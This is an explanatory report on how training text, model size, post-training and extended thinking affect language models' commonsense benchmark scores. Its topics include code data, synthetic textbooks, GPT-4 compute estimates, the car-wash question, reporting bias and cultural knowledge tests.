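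Filtering also has limits, and a filter that helps with raw web pages may do little for text that is already good. *AutoData* (2026) applied two standard filters to ClimbMix, a corpus that had already been curated, and both made models worse at predicting held-out text. The project also had language models search for better selection rules. These rules improved text prediction at most model sizes, but at the largest size the results were about the same as with unchanged ClimbMix. On a broad set of tests, the gains were not statistically significant.

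### Computer code

Training text for language models usually includes computer code, and some researchers think this improves reasoning in general. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that code was partly responsible for the improvement between two early series of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. If they were right, the kind of text used affected OpenAI's results even before GPT-4.

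The evidence is mixed. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two 2.6-billion-parameter versions of PanGu, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text and code. The version trained on code as well did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to code. But the text-only version was an existing model from 2021, so its training may have differed in other ways. Another study compared finished models and found no benefit from code on tasks based on cognitive psychology.

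Fan and colleagues varied the share of code from 25% to 45% across nine mixtures with the same total number of tokens. For the billion-parameter models, the share of code correlated negatively with scores on PIQA (−0.77) and HellaSwag (the paper gives both −0.94 and −0.80), and positively with scores on Social IQa (0.51) and CommonsenseQA (0.24). With only nine mixtures, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 could easily be chance, so the apparent benefits are much less certain than the harm.

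The researchers suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but may help with more abstract reasoning. However, mixtures with more code also had less web text. The HellaSwag scores might have fallen because the models were trained on fewer descriptions of people doing things, in which case replacing those pages with anything else could have had the same effect. Separating the effect of adding code from that of removing web text requires adding code while keeping the amount of ordinary text fixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* also includes this design. A company with a growing corpus can likewise add code without removing any prose.

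Fan and colleagues also checked whether the best mixtures were still the best after instruction tuning. On HellaSwag the order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between scores before and after. On WinoGrande the correlation was −0.31 for the smaller models and 0.32 for the larger ones. Models of this size score close to chance on WinoGrande, so the differences between mixtures may have been mostly noise even before tuning.

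### Textbooks written by a language model

In 2023 Microsoft researchers went further than filtering and had a language model write most of the training text for phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that matched several larger models on commonsense tests. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the training data, which totaled about 27 billion tokens. About 20 billion were new "textbook-like" text on 20,000 selected topics, generated to teach common sense and general knowledge, including daily activities and what other people think. The other 7 billion came from an earlier model's training data and included 6 billion tokens of computer code, the only text that was not synthetic. Llama 2, by comparison, was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

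The result raised suspicions of contamination, which is hard to rule out with synthetic text. The test questions may have been in the training data of the model that writes the text, and it could repeat their content in new words, which a search for matching strings would miss. Even without leaked questions, text written to teach common sense is likely to resemble the tests more closely than a random web page. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a later model in the series, presents a similar resemblance as an advantage of synthetic text, which it says is usually closer to the format of the answers a model will have to give.

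The model that wrote phi-1.5's textbooks had itself learned from a much larger body of text, and phi-1.5 received part of that knowledge in condensed form. Its results therefore don't show that 27 billion tokens are enough to learn common sense from scratch. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model write new documents based only on its own training sample, but these helped much less than additional real text did.

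### How often a word appears

The mix may matter because models do better with things they have read about more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with arithmetic and unit conversion in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-style models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, so they could count how often each term appeared in the training text. The models were consistently more accurate on questions with common terms. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the least common tenth.

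Someone who understands multiplication can multiply by 67 as well as by 60, even if 60 comes up far more often. The results therefore suggest that the models relied partly on familiarity. More text would help such a model by giving it more examples of rare terms, and so would a mix with a larger share of them.

This is only indirect evidence about common sense. Common numbers may also be easier to calculate with, since many are small or round. The words in a commonsense question are also rarely what makes it hard. "Trophy" and "suitcase" are ordinary words, but a model needs to know that a large object won't fit into a small container. People seldom write this down (an example of reporting bias), so word counts are a poor measure of how much relevant text a model has read.

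A more direct approach is data attribution, which estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. Ruis and colleagues used it in 2024 to find documents that contributed to factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning, as Wettig and colleagues note. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is mainly useful for explaining why a document helped, since the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next. For a HellaSwag question about bathing a dog, attribution might show whether the model's answer depends on a few how-to pages about washing pets or on thousands of passing mentions of wet dogs.

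## What else changed between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later models?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, the amount of text it trained on or the compute it used, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of its gain over GPT-3.5 came from more text. GPT-4 was probably larger than GPT-3.5, and its post-training may have been better. Many later models also reason before they answer. This can change a commonsense score even if pretraining stays the same, though in one direct comparison it added only about 3 points.

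### What OpenAI disclosed

GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI pretrained it on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

It did publish one result about scale. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted how well the finished model would predict a set of the company's own computer code. It fitted the formula

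$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The prediction was accurate, so GPT-4's loss was about what OpenAI's earlier models would lead one to expect from its compute. But compute is the only variable in the formula, and it can go into more parameters or more text.

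### Estimates of compute and size

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its *Data on AI Models* labels this estimate "Likely", which means accurate to within a factor of 10.

Since compute is about 6*ND*, dividing the estimate by 6 gives the product of parameters and tokens:

$$ND = \frac{2.1 \times 10^{25}}{6} = 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

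The table gives the number of training tokens for four possible sizes, at Epoch's central estimate and at both ends of its range.

| Parameters | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3.5 trillion | 35 trillion | 350 trillion |
| 280 billion | 1.3 trillion | 12.5 trillion | 125 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 0.35 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 35 trillion |
| 1.8 trillion | 0.19 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 19 trillion |

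Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. However, *N* in the formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many large models use a small part of their parameters per token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. If GPT-4 works similarly, it could have 1.8 trillion parameters in total and still belong in one of the upper rows, which have far more text.

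GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens in training. Epoch's central compute estimate implies that GPT-4 processed several times as many at every model size in the table. GPT-4 would have processed fewer than GPT-3 only if it used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token and Epoch's estimate is several times too high. GPT-4 therefore probably trained on more text than GPT-3. But the claim is about GPT-3.5, and Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version it lists, so its data are not enough to calculate the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

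GPT-4's performance does not narrow the possibilities for its size and amount of training data much either. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.867 for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, and 1.831 for one with 280 billion parameters trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The difference is smaller than the one the formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla, although the second model would have trained on more than six times as much text as the first.

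Some compute estimates cannot be used to explain test scores because the reasoning would be circular. Epoch AI, for example, inferred its estimate for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark results.

### Smaller models and less compute after GPT-4

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after GPT-4, appears to be much smaller. Erdil estimates that it has about 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-4, though he warns that the figure could be off by a factor of 2. He inferred it from GPT-4o's speed, 100 to 150 tokens per second, and its price, $10 per million output tokens compared with $60 for the original GPT-4.

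The table combines estimates of training compute with Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which summarizes results from many benchmarks. The range for GPT-4o comes from Epoch's analysis of OpenAI's spending.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 138 |
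| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |

GPT-5 scored much higher on the index than GPT-4.5, with about a sixth of the estimated compute. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate "Speculative", which allows an error of up to a factor of 30. But it also argues separately that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and links this to a shift toward post-training. The index covers much more than common sense, but these results make it hard to assume that a better OpenAI model must have had a larger pretraining run.

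Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers with many users have reason to train one on more text than would be ideal for its size. The Chinchilla research also led developers to use more text per parameter. Both suggest that the amount of text kept growing relative to model size. But developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and synthetic text, which can take a lot of compute to generate. A trillion tokens of synthetic text may teach a model something quite different from a trillion tokens of web pages, so a token count would not fully describe the change even if OpenAI published one.

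### An open comparison with Falcon-180B

Falcon-180B is useful for comparison because its developers, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, published the numbers that OpenAI withheld. As Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, it has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text, without repeating any. Its training compute was

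$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) = 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, which agrees with the figure the developers give and is a little under a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

Falcon-180B scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It is almost the same size as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) but trained on nearly twelve times as many tokens. A model therefore did not have to be much larger than GPT-3 to beat GPT-3.5 on these tests. This fits the view that more text helps, but Falcon's developers also filtered their text more strictly and changed the model's design, and either could have contributed. The result also doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored higher than Falcon.

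The smaller Falcon models show that model size matters too. The last row gives their average score on a broad set of language tasks.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 40 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Compute, relative to Falcon-7B | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| Average score | 60.8 | 67.1 | 70.3 |

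Falcon-40B scored 6.3 points higher than Falcon-7B, although it was trained on a third less text. Falcon-180B scored another 3.2 points higher, but it had both more parameters and more training text than Falcon-40B, so either could explain the gain. Someone who knew only that Falcon-180B had the largest corpus and the highest score might credit the corpus with the whole improvement across the three models, and it is easy to make the same mistake with GPT-4.

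### Post-training

OpenAI found that post-training made little difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4's published HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores are for the base model, so post-training cannot have raised them.

However, the study by Zhou and colleagues compared Chinese students with ChatGPT and ChatGPT Plus, which had both gone through post-training. GPT-4 might have scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the daily-life questions partly because its post-training was better. OpenAI's exam result makes a large effect less likely, but the exams covered academic subjects and the result compares two versions of GPT-4, so we can't use it to judge how well OpenAI had post-trained GPT-3.5.

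Post-training may have mattered more for earlier models. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* compared the original GPT-3 with two post-trained GPT-3.5 models on eleven commonsense datasets, using 100 questions from most of them. The table gives the results for four datasets and the average across all eleven.

| | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
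| CommonsenseQA | 38% | 81% | 74% | 20% |
| PIQA | 48% | 77% | 78% | 50% |
| Social IQa | 36% | 71% | 62% | 33% |
| HellaSwag | 19% | 61% | 67% | 25% |
| Average of eleven | 36% | 72% | 75% | – |

The average doubled from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003. The researchers think this was probably due to instruction tuning and training on human feedback, which may have helped the models use knowledge they already had. That is plausible, but text-davinci-003 had a newer base model than GPT-3, so its pretraining also differed.

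The scores in this table also greatly understate GPT-3's commonsense knowledge. On HellaSwag, it scored 19% in this study, below chance, when it had to write out an answer after seeing four solved examples. OpenAI had measured 79.3% by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the endings. The newer models needed no examples. Much of the apparent gain in common sense was therefore probably a gain in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

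Post-training can also lower a score. ChatGPT did worse than text-davinci-003 on Social IQa, but it declined to answer 13 of the 100 questions, citing insufficient information, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. It got 62 of the other 87 right, or 71%, the same as text-davinci-003.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT what knowledge each question required. For the PIQA question about making an outdoor pillow from a tin can or a trash bag, it listed five things, including how to tie a rubber band. Annotators found only two of them useful. ChatGPT had left out that tin cans are hard and that people prefer soft pillows. It could usually state such facts when asked directly, so its problem was often recognizing which facts mattered.

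Developers can also train a model directly on commonsense questions. In 2021, Lourie and colleagues combined several commonsense datasets into a collection called RAINBOW and trained a model called UNICORN on it. A high score after such training shows that a model can learn a type of question from examples, but is weak evidence of what it learned from ordinary text.

Pretraining text can also include practice questions. OpenAI deliberately added some of the training questions from GSM-8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, to GPT-4's pretraining text. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the test, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI reports no such addition for HellaSwag or WinoGrande, but the GSM-8K example shows that a change in the corpus can raise a score for reasons that have little to do with the corpus's size.

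### Thinking before answering

In extended thinking, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Many recent models can work with or without it. The two modes of one model share the same pretraining, so any difference between their scores must have another cause.

Tang (2026) made this comparison with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *BrainBench*. BrainBench has 100 short questions in 20 categories, each designed around a particular mistake. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the problem or call the provider.

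Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. Tang also tested the models on a Chinese translation of the test, and extended thinking lowered both scores there.

| | English, without thinking | English, with thinking | Chinese, without thinking | Chinese, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

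The gains in English are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 gave 10 more correct answers out of 300, and Claude gave 9 more. The paper describes ten runs per question, but 300 answers to 100 questions means three runs each. Getting four more questions right in every run would therefore add 12 correct answers, which is more than either gain.

The effect of thinking also varied by category.

| Change with thinking, in points | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
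|---|---|---|
| Recognizing requests and sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Noticing that an object has to be present | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Interpreting the scope of a word | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Avoiding common mistakes about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang suggests that models sometimes overthink, starting with a correct answer and then reasoning their way to a wrong one. This may happen, but each category has only five questions, each run three times. One answer is therefore worth 6.7 points, and even GPT-5.4's drop of 26.7 points in physics amounts to four answers. The gains in recognizing requests and sarcasm are more convincing because they were large in both models.

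The difference between generations was much larger than the effect of thinking. GPT-4o scored 39.7% on the English questions and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without thinking, a gain of 31 points. OpenAI changed the pretraining, the post-training and probably the model's size between the two models, so this gain, like GPT-4's, is hard to attribute to any one change.

Tang did not test any people, so it is unknown how the models compare with them. The questions are meant to be trivially easy for an adult. On three of them, no model ever gave the correct answer, which could mean that all eight models share a weakness or that people would also dispute the answers marked correct.

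### The car-wash question

In February 2026 another question of this kind spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to models for Opper, a company that provides access to them. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose "drive", the right answer, on the first try. When Wunderlich asked all 53 ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance.

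Rapidata, a company that collects responses from the public, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive". They chose between two buttons and had no reason to think for long, so some may have answered carelessly. But the result casts doubt on the assumption behind tests such as BrainBench that nearly everyone would answer correctly. If the car-wash question were part of a benchmark, its human score would be 71.5% by Wunderlich's method and close to 100% by the majority vote used for WinoGrande.

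Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. The small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which differ in how much a model reasons before answering, so some of these reversals may be due more to the settings than to the models. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which also reasons, was right only twice.

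The prompt can make an even larger difference. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question, with the car wash 100 meters away, using six prompts 20 times each. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. Adding facts about the user, such as where the car was parked, raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it instead to set out the situation, task, action and result raised the rate to 85%, probably because the model then had to state the goal before choosing.

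*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that these instructions worked in all 100 trials when the model received nothing else. Inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, they worked in 0% or 30% of trials. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so it must have had the necessary knowledge even when it gave the wrong answer.

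### Right answers that do not depend on the car

A model can also answer the car-wash question correctly by preferring to drive, without taking into account where the car has to be. To test for this in *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven open models. They measured how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive" and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

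A model that understood the problem would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance. Instead, all seven models' preferences changed with distance much as they did for a coffee shop, but shifted somewhat toward driving. Six of them recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always chose to drive, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small shift was enough to give it the right answer.

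Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices in two versions. In one version an unstated fact rules out the tempting option, and in the other a small edit removes the obstacle. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. The researchers score models by selectivity,

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where *p<sub>A</sub>* is how often a model chooses the more cautious option, such as driving, when the obstacle is present, and *p<sub>R</sub>* is how often it chooses that option when the obstacle is absent. A model that always chose to drive would be right every time the obstacle was present, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0.

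| | Cautious option, obstacle present | Cautious option, obstacle absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Of the ten models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than people, by a margin far too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle but often behaved as if there were one when there wasn't. It ranked fourth, but would have ranked first if the test had included only the versions with obstacles. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only items on which at least four of five raters agreed.

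The models still failed to notice some obstacles, mostly on questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination. On these questions they chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of obstacle. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on their car, the average was 46%.

Telling four of the models to think step by step changed their selectivity by no more than 0.013. This doesn't show that reasoning is useless here, because the models ran with their default settings and at least one, DeepSeek R1, always reasons before it answers, so the instruction may have added little. Of the twelve combinations of three kinds of instruction and four models, only one produced a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04.

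*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave some newer models a harder test. It used 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that make each request look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the problem and refused to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models in fewer than 30%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them. They also did not test people. Both leading models date from April 2026, before the first model that matched people on SimpleBench.

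Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. They took requests where four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task. The models then answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. But in these cases the models had already shown that they knew something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the problem and complied in 13% of all cases, and complied without mentioning any problem in 41%. Wu and colleagues did not ask the separate questions for the larger group, so some of those failures could still come from missing knowledge.

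They also found that models avoided many more of the traps when told to check first whether a task is feasible. But the test contains no feasible requests, so it doesn't measure whether the instruction also makes models object to sensible plans.

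## Which kinds of common sense are hard to learn from text?

The everyday facts hardest to learn from text are those people rarely write down. Some are too obvious to mention, such as that people breathe. Others are common knowledge only in places where people publish little. Larger models have picked up many of the obvious facts from indirect clues, but they still do much worse in some languages and on some local customs. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question on one everyday-reasoning test in English, but only 32% of the same questions in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria.

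### Murder and breathing

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme looked up how often certain words occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

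In the web text, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and more often than "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" combined. A program that estimated how common events are from these counts would rank murder above breathing. The text also misrepresents how often different accidents happen. In the United States in 2006, a mile on a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to involve a crash as a mile in a plane, but the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

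Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this reporting bias. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, and they prefer subjects people find interesting. Some knowledge may never be stated, such as the fact that a person can't grab something out of reach.

Knowledge that people rarely state can still leave traces in what they write. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested learning from sentences like these. In a corpus ten times as large, with the same mix of text, "murdered" would still outnumber "breathed" by four to one, but the corpus would also contain ten times as many of these traces. Whether more text helps therefore depends on how well a model can use the traces.

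### Green bananas

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with statistics on how often people do various things. The models had learned some facts that people rarely state, and they estimated the frequency of blinking and eating better than counts of how often text mentions those actions. Overall, though, their estimates were less accurate than the counts, mostly because they exaggerated rare events. For example, BERT's most probable completion of "The person is" was "killed".

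Shwartz and Choi also tried having models learn from disappointed expectations. In one item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to decide whether she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. Having models judge sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" as well as the ordinary versions usually lowered their scores. The models linked bugs with lost appetites but often missed the "not".

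Color is a convenient test of reporting bias because people tend to mention an object's color when it is unusual. In the books Google has scanned, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reported that language models' color associations matched text more closely than they matched human perception. The models did worst on objects with a single typical color. The paper concludes that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

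In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to much larger models. The table shows how often each model, given five solved examples, chose the right color for 198 objects with one typical color, such as carrots. The first row is the score from choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name in books.

| | Parameters | Correct |
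|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, second-smallest version | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, middle version | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its answers on the full set of 521 objects became more like people's and slightly less like the word counts. The researchers note that models in one family usually train on the same text, so PaLM's improvement probably came from size rather than a larger corpus. The text must already have contained the information that the smaller models failed to extract.

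But the word counts cover only colors directly before an object's name, so they would miss a sentence explaining that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The larger models may have memorized such sentences instead of inferring the color from indirect clues. The prompt also mattered a great deal, as the largest PaLM scored only 53.0% without solved examples.

### Captions that leave things out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, are more pessimistic, but they studied models that learn from images and text together. Someone who posts a photo of two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog". Few people would add that the cat is on the left, and nobody would mention that there are no parrots. The researchers therefore expected captions to contain little information about position, number, absence, or what happened before and after.

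Researchers searched several collections of captions for relevant words and checked samples by hand. In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimated that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% contain a negation, 0.2% describe an order in time and 1.7% give a count of objects. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

To measure the effect of scale, researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that picks the caption that best fits an image. The versions differed in size, number of captioned training images (from 80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Greater scale did not help with position or time and hardly helped with negation. It helped with counting, but they estimate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

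The results look quite different for models that write answers instead of matching captions.

| | Position | Negation | Counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest OpenCLIP | 28.4% | 12.7% | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| Molmo 7B-D (open model) | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |

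OpenAI's o1 (2024) came close to human performance on position and time. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so its success could be due to scale, better data or its design. These results support the title's claim well for OpenCLIP, but they don't show that scale can't help other kinds of model.

People supply the missing information more often when they are asked for it. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption collection, 2 captions included a negation and 2 referred to an order in time. When the instructions asked for these details, 52 captions included a negation and 44 referred to an order in time.

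The researchers then tested whether such data improves a model. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on about 26,000 more examples. When 39% of these involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same amount of ordinary data, it rose only to 50.7%. The difference between the two results is 19 of 507 questions, so some of it could be chance. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions about images, not from the new captions, so the experiment does not directly test the new instructions.

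The findings about captions may not apply to models that learn only from text. A novel or a repair manual has to describe where things are and what happens next, because the reader can't see them.

### Facts that few people write about

A fact can also be hard to learn because few documents mention it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this with trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This method is rough, since in a sample of 300 documents it found, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

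BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. This works out at roughly

$$\frac{55 - 25}{\log_{10}(10{,}000 / 10)} = 10$$

points for each tenfold increase, or 3 points per doubling.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models struggle with rare facts because few documents mention them or because the questions are harder. They took a sample of questions, deleted all the relevant documents from a training corpus and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, it did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It lost little on the others, which the full-corpus model could rarely answer anyway. So the documents themselves made a difference. People who could read a relevant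 passage did best on the rarest facts.

The researchers doubt that larger corpora would solve the problem. They think a corpus five times as large would usually add little, and new sources might not help much either, because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. They also extended the trend for model size in a straight line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, almost six million times as many as it has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10<sup>15</sup>, for competitive accuracy on rare facts. Neither figure should be taken literally, since a similar straight-line forecast for WinoGrande proved far too pessimistic.

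*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also less accurate on questions about obscure people and things than on questions about well-known ones. Even for the best-known academics, it answered only 16% of questions correctly.

Kandpal and colleagues tested trivia questions and leave open whether the pattern holds for common sense. A fact about Dante connects two names that a program can search for. Knowing that a large trophy won't fit into a small suitcase involves no such names, and a model can learn it from sentences about boots and boxes. Common sense that depends on particular names, such as those of local dishes and festivals, should behave more like trivia.

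Questions about rare facts become much easier if a model can look the facts up. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt raised the scores of open models, especially on rare facts. Looking up a fact helps only if someone has written it down and the model, or its search program, can tell what to look for.

### Common sense in other countries

GPT-4's trouble with Fuzhou porridge, in the test with Chinese students, fits a wider pattern. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,696 questions about everyday life in 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (packets of tissues). The researchers kept a question only if at least four of five people from the country or region agreed on the answer.

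In the easy version, a model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 60.4% |
| o1 | 89.6% | 61.5% |
| People | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 6.25% |

The hard version makes the models look worse partly because they must get all four judgments right to earn the point. If mistakes are independent, GPT-4o's 60.4% corresponds to getting 88% of single judgments right (0.88 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.60), and GPT-3.5's 34.5% corresponds to 77%. The easy version makes the models look better, because a program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40%. The human score also makes people look better, because the researchers had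 removed the questions on which local people disagreed.

All the questions are in English, so a model can't fail because it doesn't know the local language. Yet on the hard version, seven leading models averaged highest on North America (57.9%) and lowest on the Middle East (37.8%), with 41.5% on South America and eastern Europe. On East Asia, the Chinese models Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 scored 58.8% and 61.3%, below GPT-4o's 64.6%.

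*Global PIQA* tests newer models in the local languages. More than 350 researchers wrote 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of these questions involve local food, customs or other cultural details. They also translated 103 English questions with as little cultural content as possible into 131 varieties. The revised version tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all from early 2026. Some of these models average over 90% on both sets of questions.

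The table gives the best score by any model in a few languages. The local questions have two options and the translated ones have four, so it also gives scores corrected for guessing, in brackets.

| | Translated questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 100% (100) | 96% (92) |
| Shekhawati (India) | 96% (95) | 96% (92) |
| Swahili | 98% (97) | 90% (80) |
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95% (93) | 76% (52) |
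| Lingala (Central Africa) | 92% (89) | 72% (44) |
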